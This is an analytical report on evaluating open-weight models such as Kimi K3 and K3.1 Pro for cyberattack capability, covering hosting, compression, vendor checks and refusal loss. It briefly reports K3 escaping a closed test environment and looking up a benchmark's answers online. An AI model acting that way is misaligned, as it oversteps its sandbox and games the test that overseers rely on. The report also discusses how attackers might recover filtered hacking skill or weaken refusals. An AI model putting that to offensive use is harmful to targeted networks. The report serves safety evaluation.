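*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before the model's weights were released. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. The two agencies do not say who hosted the copy they tested, or at what precision or reasoning effort it ran. They say only that they ran a selective set of cyber evaluations because of the specifics of the hosting setup.

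One of these was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The steps range from low ones, such as crashing the program, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

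The agencies also had K3 attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it starts with reconnaissance and breaking into a website, continues with stealing passwords and moving between machines, and ends with taking data out of the network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten.

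Zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 9 percent on similar tasks, still far below the strongest models' 49 percent. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the network test shows that K3 can complete such an attack but gives only a rough idea of how often.

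The agencies then placed K3 on a single scale of cyber ability. Their method draws on item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task together. On their scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In its simplest form, that means

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it, or odds of 1. With 400 more points of ability, it has a 91 percent chance, or odds of 10. The agencies based K3's score only on ExploitBench and gave the score a wider confidence interval than those of the other models, which they tested on more tasks from several areas of cybersecurity.

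A wider interval allows for the small number of tasks, but it cannot show whether K3 is better at other kinds of hacking than at exploiting browser flaws. The network test gives some sign that it may be, because K3 completed 60 percent as many steps as the strongest US models but got only 42 percent of their score on ExploitBench. The two measures are not really comparable, since later steps in the network attack are harder than earlier ones, but the difference is a reason not to treat the single figure as K3's general level of hacking ability.

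### Closed models without safeguards, K3 as served

The agencies tested the US models without the system-level safeguards that are switched on for the companies' customers, to measure the most those models could do. They tested K3 as its host served it.

This probably made little difference to the scores. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network, so it probably lost few points to refusals. The low ExploitBench score reflects what K3 could do in that setup.

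The difference matters more to anyone who treats the gap between K3 and the US models as a safety margin. An ordinary attacker in July 2026 could not get the US models in the form the agencies tested. The attacker could choose K3, which would attempt the task, or a stronger model whose safeguards might block the request. The agencies did not measure how much of an attack the public versions of the US models would have completed. If the safeguards worked well, K3 may have been more useful for some attacks despite its lower score.

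The agencies also report no attempt to retrain K3 for hacking, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. They could hardly have tried without the weights. Their comparison therefore uses a result close to the developer target for K3 and results nearer to the worst-case target for the closed models. Retraining raised gpt-oss's cyber scores very little, but gpt-oss was a weaker model from a year earlier, and nobody has published the same experiment on K3.

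### Rented copies and self-hosted copies

Even when weights are public, evaluators do not always run them on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the source of the estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The weights of both were already public, but AISI ran them through third-party hosts rather than on its own machines or through the developers' services. The paper mentions this only in a note about costs, and does not name the hosts or give the precision at which they ran the models.

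AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with some technical background to problems that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even at release.

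V4-Pro sometimes refused short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). When it did, AISI repeated the request until it complied. This suits a capability test, because a refusal that disappears on the second or third request would not stop an attacker. Counting refusals only on first requests would have made the model look somewhat safer.

AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do, because it did not look for prompts or optimisations suited to them. AISI does not discuss another possible source of error, third-party hosting. A host that uses the wrong settings or converts a model poorly is much more likely to make it look weaker than stronger. Both errors would widen the measured gap, so the estimate of four to seven months is more likely to be too long than too short.

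The joint test's figure for GLM-5.2, step 11, probably comes from AISI's own study, where the model stalled at the same step. If so, K3 and GLM-5.2 may have been tested on different hosts. A six-step lead is probably too large for a difference in hosts to explain, but the agencies don't give enough detail to check.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, hosted K3 itself and reported three sets of tests in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. One set consists of short technical challenges, and K3 solved several of them, including browser exploitation and forging certificates. K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's testing to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, and closed models began to succeed only in early 2026. On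 FrontierCyber, where a model has to find new flaws in real software, K3 made progress but had no verified success.

Irregular's findings broadly agree with the government test. In both, K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, could sometimes complete a long attack, and remained behind the best closed models. Because the two tests used different hosting arrangements, this is some evidence that the agencies' host had not badly degraded the model. The comparison can't show whether hosting had smaller effects, because Irregular used different tasks and gives no success rates.

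A tester who hosts a model can choose the software, fix the settings and confirm that the files match the developer's. Readers benefit only if the tester reports those choices, and Irregular does not state the precision or the software it used. CAISI likewise does not say how it hosted the models in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model that it tested in November 2025. It gives scores on eight benchmarks, such as 40.0 percent on the hacking test Cybench against 49.5 percent for gpt-oss, and refers readers to its earlier DeepSeek evaluation for the methods. CAISI also counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In its first month, K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads as gpt-oss, so the most capable open model may account for little of the typical use.

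### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removed hacking data

Moonshot introduced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The model's hacking ability rose along with its other abilities. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

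To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In its internal test, a model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the program's usual defences switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the main scores:

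| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the extra training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. General coding skill also carries over to writing exploits.

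An attacker may be able to make up the difference just by trying more often. If the filtered model solves 81 percent of tasks in three attempts, the formula that OpenAI's researchers used for repeated attempts gives the number it needs to reach 90.5 percent as

k = 3 × (ln 0.095 / ln 0.19)^(1/α)

The ratio of the logarithms is 1.42. If the attempts are independent (α = 1), k is 4.3, so five attempts would be enough. If the model often repeats its mistakes (α = 0.5), it would need about six. This calculation assumes that all the tasks are equally hard, but the model might fail the hardest ones however many times it tries. Still, two or three extra attempts would be little burden for an attacker working on copied software without time pressure.

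Retraining is the other obvious way to recover the lost ability. Moonshot published a comparison of two builds that it trained itself. Maier's detailed account of the cyber section includes no experiment in which anyone retrained the released model on security data and measured how much of the 9.5 points came back. Such an experiment would be the counterpart of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. A model of this design can reach 90.5 percent with the right data, as the unfiltered build did. But nobody has shown how much data and computing an attacker would need to reach that score from the released weights, and a worst-case claim depends on that figure.

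Moonshot's standard for release also differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with existing open models, while Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Attackers can use those closed models only through services that filter requests and suspend accounts, so they reduce the added risk of an open release less than equally capable open models would.

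By some outside measures, K3.1 Pro did move ahead of the open models available to attackers. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On the company's Cyber Index, K3 scored 41 percent, K3.1 Pro 64 percent and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57 percent. Moonshot's own test ranked DeepSeek above K3.1 Pro, but the two tests cover different skills and may have used different DeepSeek versions. Whether a model trails its rivals in cyber ability depends on the test and on which copy of each rival is tested.

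### AISI's test of December 2026

By December the weights of K3.1 Pro had been public for about a month. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it on three new simulated networks with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI ran Kimi as released, through an API, and Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. The comparison was therefore unequal in the same way as in July, although this time AISI could have downloaded the open model.

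Both models used the same agent software and had no internet connection. Blocking internet access matters with this family of models because, as Constantin notes, K3 had escaped from a closed test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

The first network had antivirus software on every machine, and the attacker started inside the network. K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. In a harder version, the attacker had to break in from outside through a vulnerable website. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never got past step 21. The third network had no known weakness, and neither model broke into it in 12 attempts each. A successful Kimi run cost about $42.

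With so few attempts, AISI could not rule out modest differences between the two models. Its conclusion that they are comparable is also consistent with the July estimate, since K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5.

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. AISI used no jailbreak or retraining, so the developer's configuration was already dangerous for network attacks. A more determined tester might find greater capability. AISI did not test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot's data removal was meant to reduce, so the result does not show whether the removal worked. It does show that a model can lose some skill at writing exploits and still match a leading closed model from a few months earlier at breaking into networks, where an attacker can rely largely on stolen passwords and planted weaknesses.

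### Moonshot's checks on other companies' copies

Once the weights are public, many companies can offer the same model, and its performance can differ between them. Willison (2026) counted seven providers selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on July 27, the day Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot AI said in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that the performance of Kimi K2, an earlier model, was inconsistent across vendors and that customers had no easy way to check.

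Moonshot AI released its later tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with the K2.6 model. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores after the release of K2 Thinking. A large share of these cases came from wrong settings for temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and top-p, which limits that choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to a given total. Moonshot made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. It then found a large difference between its API and a third party's on another benchmark, tested more hosts, and concluded that such differences were widespread.

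The verifier has six parts:

- Pre-Verification confirms that the host enforces the required settings. A host has to pass it before going on to the benchmarks.
- OCRBench is a five-minute check that the model can read text in images.
- MMMU Pro uses varied questions with pictures to test how the host prepares images for the model.
- AIME2025 uses mathematics problems with long answers to expose memory faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss.
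- K2VV ToolCall checks whether the model calls outside tools at the right moments and in the right format.
- SWE-Bench tests the model on complete programming tasks. Moonshot has not published this part, because it depends on the company's own test environment.

The tool-call check compares a host's copy with Moonshot's on the same requests and reports an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (calls made by both) / (calls by Moonshot's copy + calls by the host's copy)

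If Moonshot's copy calls a tool on 100 requests, the host's copy calls one on 90, and 80 of those requests are the same, F1 is 160 / 190, or 0.84. Perfect agreement gives 1. The score falls when the host's copy misses calls or makes extra ones, so it measures closeness to the original's behaviour and not just ability.

The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. A host that passes has shown that its copy performs much like Moonshot's on mathematics, images, tools and programming, under Moonshot's settings. An evaluator who rents the model from that host can be more confident that the host did not cause a low capability score. Neither of the July 2026 government reports mentions such a check on the hosts it used.

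Hosts can also change the precision of a model that is already at 4 bits. In August, NVIDIA (2026) published a version of K3 for companies that use its processors. It converted the experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, and reduced much of the attention layers' weights from 16 to 8 bits. Both versions can be called "4-bit K3", but only the MXFP4 version has the developer's precision. On six capability benchmarks, no score changed by more than about 0.8 points, and three rose slightly. NVIDIA reports no refusal test. Its tested setup also limits the model to 196,608 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, less than a fifth of K3's maximum, and the six scores do not show whether that limit would hurt a cyberattack that runs to millions of tokens.

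Moonshot's verifier doesn't test refusals either. None of its six parts sends the model a harmful request, so a host could pass with a copy that refuses much less often than the original, or without the filters Moonshot may use on its own service. The K3 licence gives Moonshot some influence over large hosts, because businesses that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with the company. The licence also mentions "certified inference partners" but doesn't list the requirements for certification.

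Moonshot could easily add a refusal check by sending the same harmful requests to its own copy and the host's and comparing the answers, as it already does with tool calls. If one copy refused 95 percent of requests and the other 88 percent, sending about 250 requests to each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

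## Compressed copies on personal hardware: which ones people run and what they can do

Kimi K3 needs a rack of specialised processors, but people who run models on their own computers mostly use much smaller models, compressed to about 4 bits per weight. To measure the typical target, which is the average over copies weighted by use, an evaluator has to know how common each copy is. Evidence of this comes from default settings, download counts and scans of computers left open to the internet.

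### What people download and run

Ollama is a free program that downloads and runs an open model with a single short command. It uses a default version unless the user specifies another. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of how compression affects a model's vocabulary, gives the default for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as Q4_K_M, a GGUF format that stores most weights at 4 bits and some at higher precision. Their developers released all three models at 16 bits, so a user who doesn't specify a version gets a post-training quantization instead of the developer configuration.

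Compressed models are widely available and heavily downloaded. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports more than 81 million downloads on Ollama's page for Llama-3.2 and over 200,000 GGUF builds on Hugging Face. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of new models, counted 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files in five days.

These figures don't measure how many people use a file or how often. A server may download the same file every time it restarts, and an office may use a single download for a year. The same copy can also be posted on several pages, which splits its count. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), an audit of public compressed files, found the same compressed weights of Phi-3.5-mini in four places, some under unrelated names.

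The best direct evidence on precision is a scan that security researchers at SentinelLABS ran with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected computers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, was on 48 percent of them and was the most common quantization on university, cloud and home networks. Of all the quantizations recorded, 72 percent were 4-bit and 19 percent were 16-bit. The most common model size, 8 to 14 billion weights, was on 26 percent of servers.

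The scan has large gaps. Ollama accepts connections only from its own computer unless the owner changes a setting, so SentinelLABS could not reach laptops with the default setup. The average server had three or four models installed, and the percentages count each one equally, whether someone tried it once or uses it all day.

A scan for Ollama also misses other programs, including LM Studio, a popular desktop alternative. Patodiya cites a separate internet-wide count of more than 320,000 exposed services running language models, of which 155,423 used Ollama, so the scan would miss more than half of even the exposed services. It would also miss the companies that sell access to open models, which may handle far more requests than all home users together.

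A 4-bit label also doesn't show who rounded the weights. For the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models above, someone rounded a finished 16-bit model, but a 4-bit copy of gpt-oss may be exactly what OpenAI released. A survey of typical deployment would therefore have to record each file's format and origin as well as its number of bits.

### Public files that do not work

Some files that people download are useless. Patodiya tested every file in the official Ollama library that was no larger than 8 gigabytes, had a precision stated in its name, and contained a model that could follow instructions and write code. There were 305 such files from 15 model lines, and Patodiya also tested 22 popular community files from Hugging Face. Each file was given 15 easy programming tasks, which took about 30 seconds. If a file solved two or fewer while higher-precision copies of the same model did well, Patodiya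 ran it on all 164 tasks of HumanEval+, a standard programming benchmark.

Seven official files, or 2.3 percent, failed. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the other solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with at most four billion weights: four of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two of Llama-3.2-1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. The library had 48 files of that kind, so about one in seven failed.

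To check whether the files had been damaged during conversion or upload, Patodiya downloaded the developers' original weights for five of the seven and compressed them with the recipe indicated in the files' metadata. The rebuilt weights matched the library's exactly, so the recipe itself had produced weights that didn't work.

The recipe lacked calibration, in which the maker of a compressed copy runs sample text through the original model, records how strongly each part of a layer responds, and chooses rounding steps that protect the most influential weights. llama.cpp stores these records in an "importance matrix". When Patodiya added one to the 2-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and changed nothing else, the number of tasks it solved rose from 0 to between 106 and 113 out of 164, depending on the sample text. The library's 4-bit copy solved 132.

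Calibration is only part of the explanation. It helped less at 3 bits than at 2, and one of the 3-bit copies never got past 30 tasks. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked after compression with the same uncalibrated recipe. Patodiya did not rebuild the two Llama files, so the cause of their failure is unknown.

Two community copies of another model, deepseek-coder-6.7B, lacked a prompt template, so Ollama used a generic one. With the right template, one copy's score rose from 16 to 98 tasks and the other's from 18 to 101.

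An evaluator could easily mistake any of these faults for a limit of the model, because the broken files load normally and produce text at full speed. When asked for a one-line function, one of the 3-bit copies wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of it, but no working code. A copy like that scores zero on a dangerous-capability test, which makes the model look weaker than it is.

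The same copy can look safe on a refusal test. A grader that searches its answers for harmful content finds none and gives it a perfect score, even though the copy refused nothing. Gibberish would also pass under OpenAI's measure for gpt-oss, which is the share of responses that don't break its content policy. A grader that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would find no refusals and make the copy look unsafe. Testers can avoid both errors by first giving each copy harmless tasks of similar difficulty and by counting incoherent answers separately from refusals.

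Patodiya's 2.3 percent figure covers only programming and only files small enough for an ordinary computer. Bad compression recipes also affect large models. Unsloth measured perplexity (lower is better) for several compressed copies of Kimi K3. The released weights scored 1.46, and Unsloth's smallest copy, at 594 gigabytes, scored 2.58. Another publisher's 619-gigabyte copy scored 54.56. Unsloth has an interest in making rivals look bad, but the choice of test text is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

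### Capability lost at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Among copies that work, compression to 8 bits lowers scores very little. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 8-bit copies running as agents (models that use tools over many steps) in ten combinations of model and task and found no significant fall in score.

A large model usually loses little capability at 4 bits. In a July 2025 post on Hugging Face, the user Fernanda24 reported that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 60.9 percent on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises. The 16-bit score was 61.8 percent, a difference of two exercises.

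*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) provides the most useful series of results for a large model. It compares compressed copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324 with DeepSeek's own service, which ran at 8 bits, the precision at which DeepSeek released the weights. Here too, then, the baseline is not 16 bits. With the standard llama.cpp formats, the average score fell by 1.35 percent at 4 bits, 1.85 percent at 3 bits and 14.66 percent at 2 bits.

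In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They applied several compression methods to each model. *ProQuant* (2026) introduces a method for mixture-of-experts models and compares it with three older methods at an average of 2.5 bits per expert weight. The table gives scores in percent, and ranges show the spread across compression methods.

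| Model and test | Reference copy | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 to 2.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 57.9 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, GPQA (graduate science) | 60.5 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, MBPP (basic programming) | 89.0 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 83.3–86.7 | 63.3–83.3 | |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 50.0–80.0 | 20.0–63.3 | |
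| Qwen mixture-of-experts model, MATH-500 | 95.4 | | | 39.8–93.2 |

Compression lowers scores more on harder tasks. At 2 bits, DeepSeek lost six points on basic programming but almost 27 on competition mathematics. An evaluator who tested a compressed copy only on easy questions would miss most of the loss, and dangerous-capability tests tend to resemble the hard questions.

Compression also hurts small models more than large ones. With AWQ at 3 bits, Qwen3-4B fell from 76.7 to 20.0 on AIME, while Qwen3-30B fell from 86.7 to 73.3. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points, and a difference of a few points between two copies means little. The DeepSeek scores on AIME varied by several points between runs, which is probably why the 3-bit copy appears to beat the 4-bit one.

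The choice of compression method can matter more than a whole bit of precision. In the last row, the three older methods scored between 39.8 and 51.8, while the new one scored 93.2 at the same size. On a test of calling outside tools, the older methods lowered the same model's score from 63.0 to about 30, while the new one lowered it to 56.3. A result such as "this model loses half its mathematical ability at 2.5 bits" is therefore a result about one method. Attackers can wait for a better method and compress the original weights again.

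Compression can lengthen a model's reasoning even when the answer is still right. Lian and colleagues counted the tokens in each chain of thought. For Qwen3-30B, three of the four methods at 4 bits lengthened the reasoning by 4 to 14 percent on average. For Qwen3-4B at 3 bits, two methods made it almost four times as long. If a test limits the number of tokens, a compressed copy may run out before it finishes, and its score will then depend partly on the limit.

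### Small losses over many steps

A cyberattack or a large programming job takes many steps, and a small loss at each one can add up. If a model has to complete n steps, succeeds at each with probability p, and cannot recover from a failure, then

P(complete) = p^n

The network attack that AISI and CAISI set for Kimi K3 has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 98 percent of the time would finish the attack 52 percent of the time (0.98^32). At 97 percent per step, it would finish 38 percent of the time. A one-point drop in the per-step success rate, too small for most benchmarks to detect, therefore reduces the number of successful attacks by more than a quarter.

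The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that one failure ends the attempt. Real agents can often retry a failed step. If the model gets one independent second try at every step, the chance of failing a step falls from 2 percent to 0.04 percent for the better copy, and from 3 percent to 0.09 percent for the worse one. The chances of finishing become 98.7 and 97.2 percent, a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

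Jang and colleagues observed this effect in agents acting as customer-service staff for a simulated telephone company. Failed tool calls ended an episode only when there were ten of them. The 16-bit copy of Gemma-4-31B succeeded in 66.7 percent of episodes and the 4-bit copy in 65.4 percent, which is not a significant difference. But 38.3 percent of the 4-bit copy's calls named a tool it did not have, compared with 19.5 percent for the 16-bit copy. When the researchers counted any episode with more than two failed calls as a failure, the gap in success rates grew from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points.

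Most of the other models showed no such damage. Qwen-3.6-27B made almost no errors of this kind at either 16 or 4 bits. Where compression did harm, it mainly increased the kinds of mistakes the model already made, and the harm appeared between 8 and 4 bits. Error counts from the original model therefore help somewhat in predicting which models compression will harm, though another Gemma model had just as high an error rate at 16 bits and barely changed.

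How much compression weakens a model for cyberattacks depends partly on the target. A 4-bit model's extra errors matter little when the attacker works on a copy of the software and can retry freely, but they matter more on a live network.

Agents that write code show a similar pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on competition problems, with a tool for running their programs. Two methods of 4-bit compression caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but the test was small. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fell from 13.9 to about 11 percent, losing more than a fifth of its successes, and the test could not rule out chance as the cause.

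The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, relied more on running code after compression with AWQ. At 16 bits, it solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some. After compression, it solved none without running code and 25 with it. Testing the model without the ability to run code might have shown a loss much larger than two problems.

### A direct test on software vulnerabilities

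García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation, in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*. They ran twelve configurations of Qwen models on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Each agent received the source code of a real program and a description of a known flaw, and had to write an input that would crash the flawed version but not the repaired one. Writing such an input is an early step towards a working attack. Each configuration tried each of the ten tasks three times.

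Five pairs of configurations differed only in precision. The compressed copies succeeded in 17, 19, 18, 15 and 21 of 30 runs, and their 16-bit counterparts in 18, 18, 14, 14 and 21, respectively. With so few runs, a moderate loss could have gone undetected, but there is no evidence here that 8-bit or 4-bit compression makes these models much less useful for finding crashes.

On the four hardest tasks, the 8-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in eight of 12 runs and the 16-bit copy in only four. Compression had made the model faster, not more capable. The 8-bit copy produced 41.5 tokens per second against 23.3 for the 16-bit copy, and seven of the 16-bit copy's 12 runs hit the two-hour time limit. The researchers calculated that two of the four extra successes would have been impossible at the slower speed. On the six easier tasks, the 16-bit copy did better, succeeding in 17 of 18 runs against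 13 for the 8-bit copy.

As a rule of thumb, a compressed copy scores no higher than its source model when both have as much time as they need. On a fixed machine with a deadline, the faster compressed copy may complete more of a task, so the most dangerous configuration an attacker with one graphics card could run may well be a compressed one.

The model's age mattered far more than its precision. On the four hard tasks, the Qwen3.5 configurations succeeded in a combined 7 of 96 runs, while the two Qwen3.8 configurations succeeded in a combined 12 of 24. Someone with modest hardware gains more from downloading this year's model than from getting enough memory to run last year's at 16 bits.

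### The memory that a very large model needs

Memory decides which of these copies a person can run at all. The weights of a model take up

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The second column shows the resulting figures for a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3. The third shows the sizes of real K3 files that Unsloth lists.

| Precision | By the formula | Real file |
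|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 terabytes | |
| 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 1.56 terabytes (Moonshot's precision) |
| 2 bits | 0.7 terabytes | 0.86 terabytes |
| 1 bit | 0.35 terabytes | 0.59 terabytes |

The real files are larger because they include the scales that blocks of weights share and store some parts of the model at higher precision. The "1-bit" file averages about 1.7 bits per weight. The 16-bit row has no real file because Moonshot never released one.

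Compressing K3 this far changes it noticeably. In Unsloth's tests, the 2-bit copy's most likely next token matched the original's 90 percent of the time, and the 1-bit copy's matched 79 percent of the time. Unsloth later warned that such figures make compressed copies seem closer to the original than they are. A very compressed copy of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the original on 77 percent of single tokens, but its agreement over 32 tokens in a row was only about 8 percent. Unsloth advises against using 1-bit copies of Qwen3.8-27B as agents, because they get stuck in loops and call tools wrongly or not at all.

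Larger models seem to lose less capability when compressed. Unsloth reports that its 1-bit copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.8 percent on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, and 69.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent works through a command line. These figures come from the copy's own publisher. Even so, a copy that completes about two thirds of such tasks can still act as an agent, so an evaluator cannot assume that extreme compression makes a strong model harmless.

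### The attacker with a server and the user with a laptop

The 1-bit K3 needs 610 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on an expensive workstation but not on a laptop. Fitting K3 into 32 gigabytes would require storing each weight in less than a tenth of a bit. A laptop owner who wants to run a model privately will use something like a 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits, which takes 14 gigabytes.

An attacker with money can rent the hardware. Kummer's *It's Time to Deploy* describes running Moonshot's official 4-bit K3 two days after its release, on eight rented processors for $56.79 an hour. At that price, a million dollars pays for about 17,600 hours, or two years of continuous use. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions to spend when it estimated the risks of gpt-oss, and such an attacker could easily afford to run K3 as released.

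Evaluators need a different test for each of the two users. If a 2-bit copy cannot carry out an attack in testing, the result may understate what the attacker with a server can do, because that person has the full 4-bit model. The understatement would be small for a good 4-bit copy of a model released at 16 bits, but could be very large for a 2-bit copy or one made with a poor compression method. To support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the test has to include the strongest copy the attacker can run, at the highest precision the developer released.

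Conversely, K3's score on a server overstates what someone with a laptop can do, because K3 is too large to run on a laptop even when compressed. An estimate for laptop users should come from testing small models that fit on a laptop, in the formats people download, on a machine with ordinary speed and memory. That estimate matters if many people could misuse a model at home, even though a rented server could run a more capable one.

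Renting the full model does not guarantee a fair test of it either. Kummer used K3 to find warning signs in company filings. It found 42 percent of them with one server setting missing and 61 percent with the setting in place, close to the 64 percent it found on Moonshot's own service. The missing setting had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, and the server gave no warning. Both runs used the official 4-bit weights, and the difference between them was larger than almost any loss from careful 4-bit compression in the tests above.

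## Refusals before and after compression: the matched experiments of 2025 and 2026

Careful compression to 4 bits reduces a large model's capability only slightly, but it could still weaken refusals, which developers train separately, late in the process. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this by sending the same harmful requests to models before and after compression. Their results range from no change to the loss of most refusals.

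Some of the experiments report the refusal rate, and others report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A model that refuses less usually has a higher attack success rate, although an incoherent answer is neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

### Two studies from 2025

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with four methods. AWQ and QUIK round weights one at a time, though QUIK leaves some of the most important ones unrounded. QUIP# and AQLM round small groups of weights together, using shared tables of allowed combinations.

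To make the test hard, the researchers took an existing set of questions, had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model was to decline each one, and dropped those it put below 50 percent. After a manual check, 1,067 questions remained. An AI judge graded the answers and agreed with human graders 92 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of answers the judge graded safe.

| Copy | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
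|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4 bits, QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4 bits, QUIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2 bits, AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| 2 bits, QUIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |

The number of bits predicts these scores poorly. QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, and Llama did better at 2 bits with AQLM than at 4 bits with QUIP#. The results also depended on the questions. With AWQ, Llama lost only 0.6 points on the original, easier set but 3.6 on the harder one.

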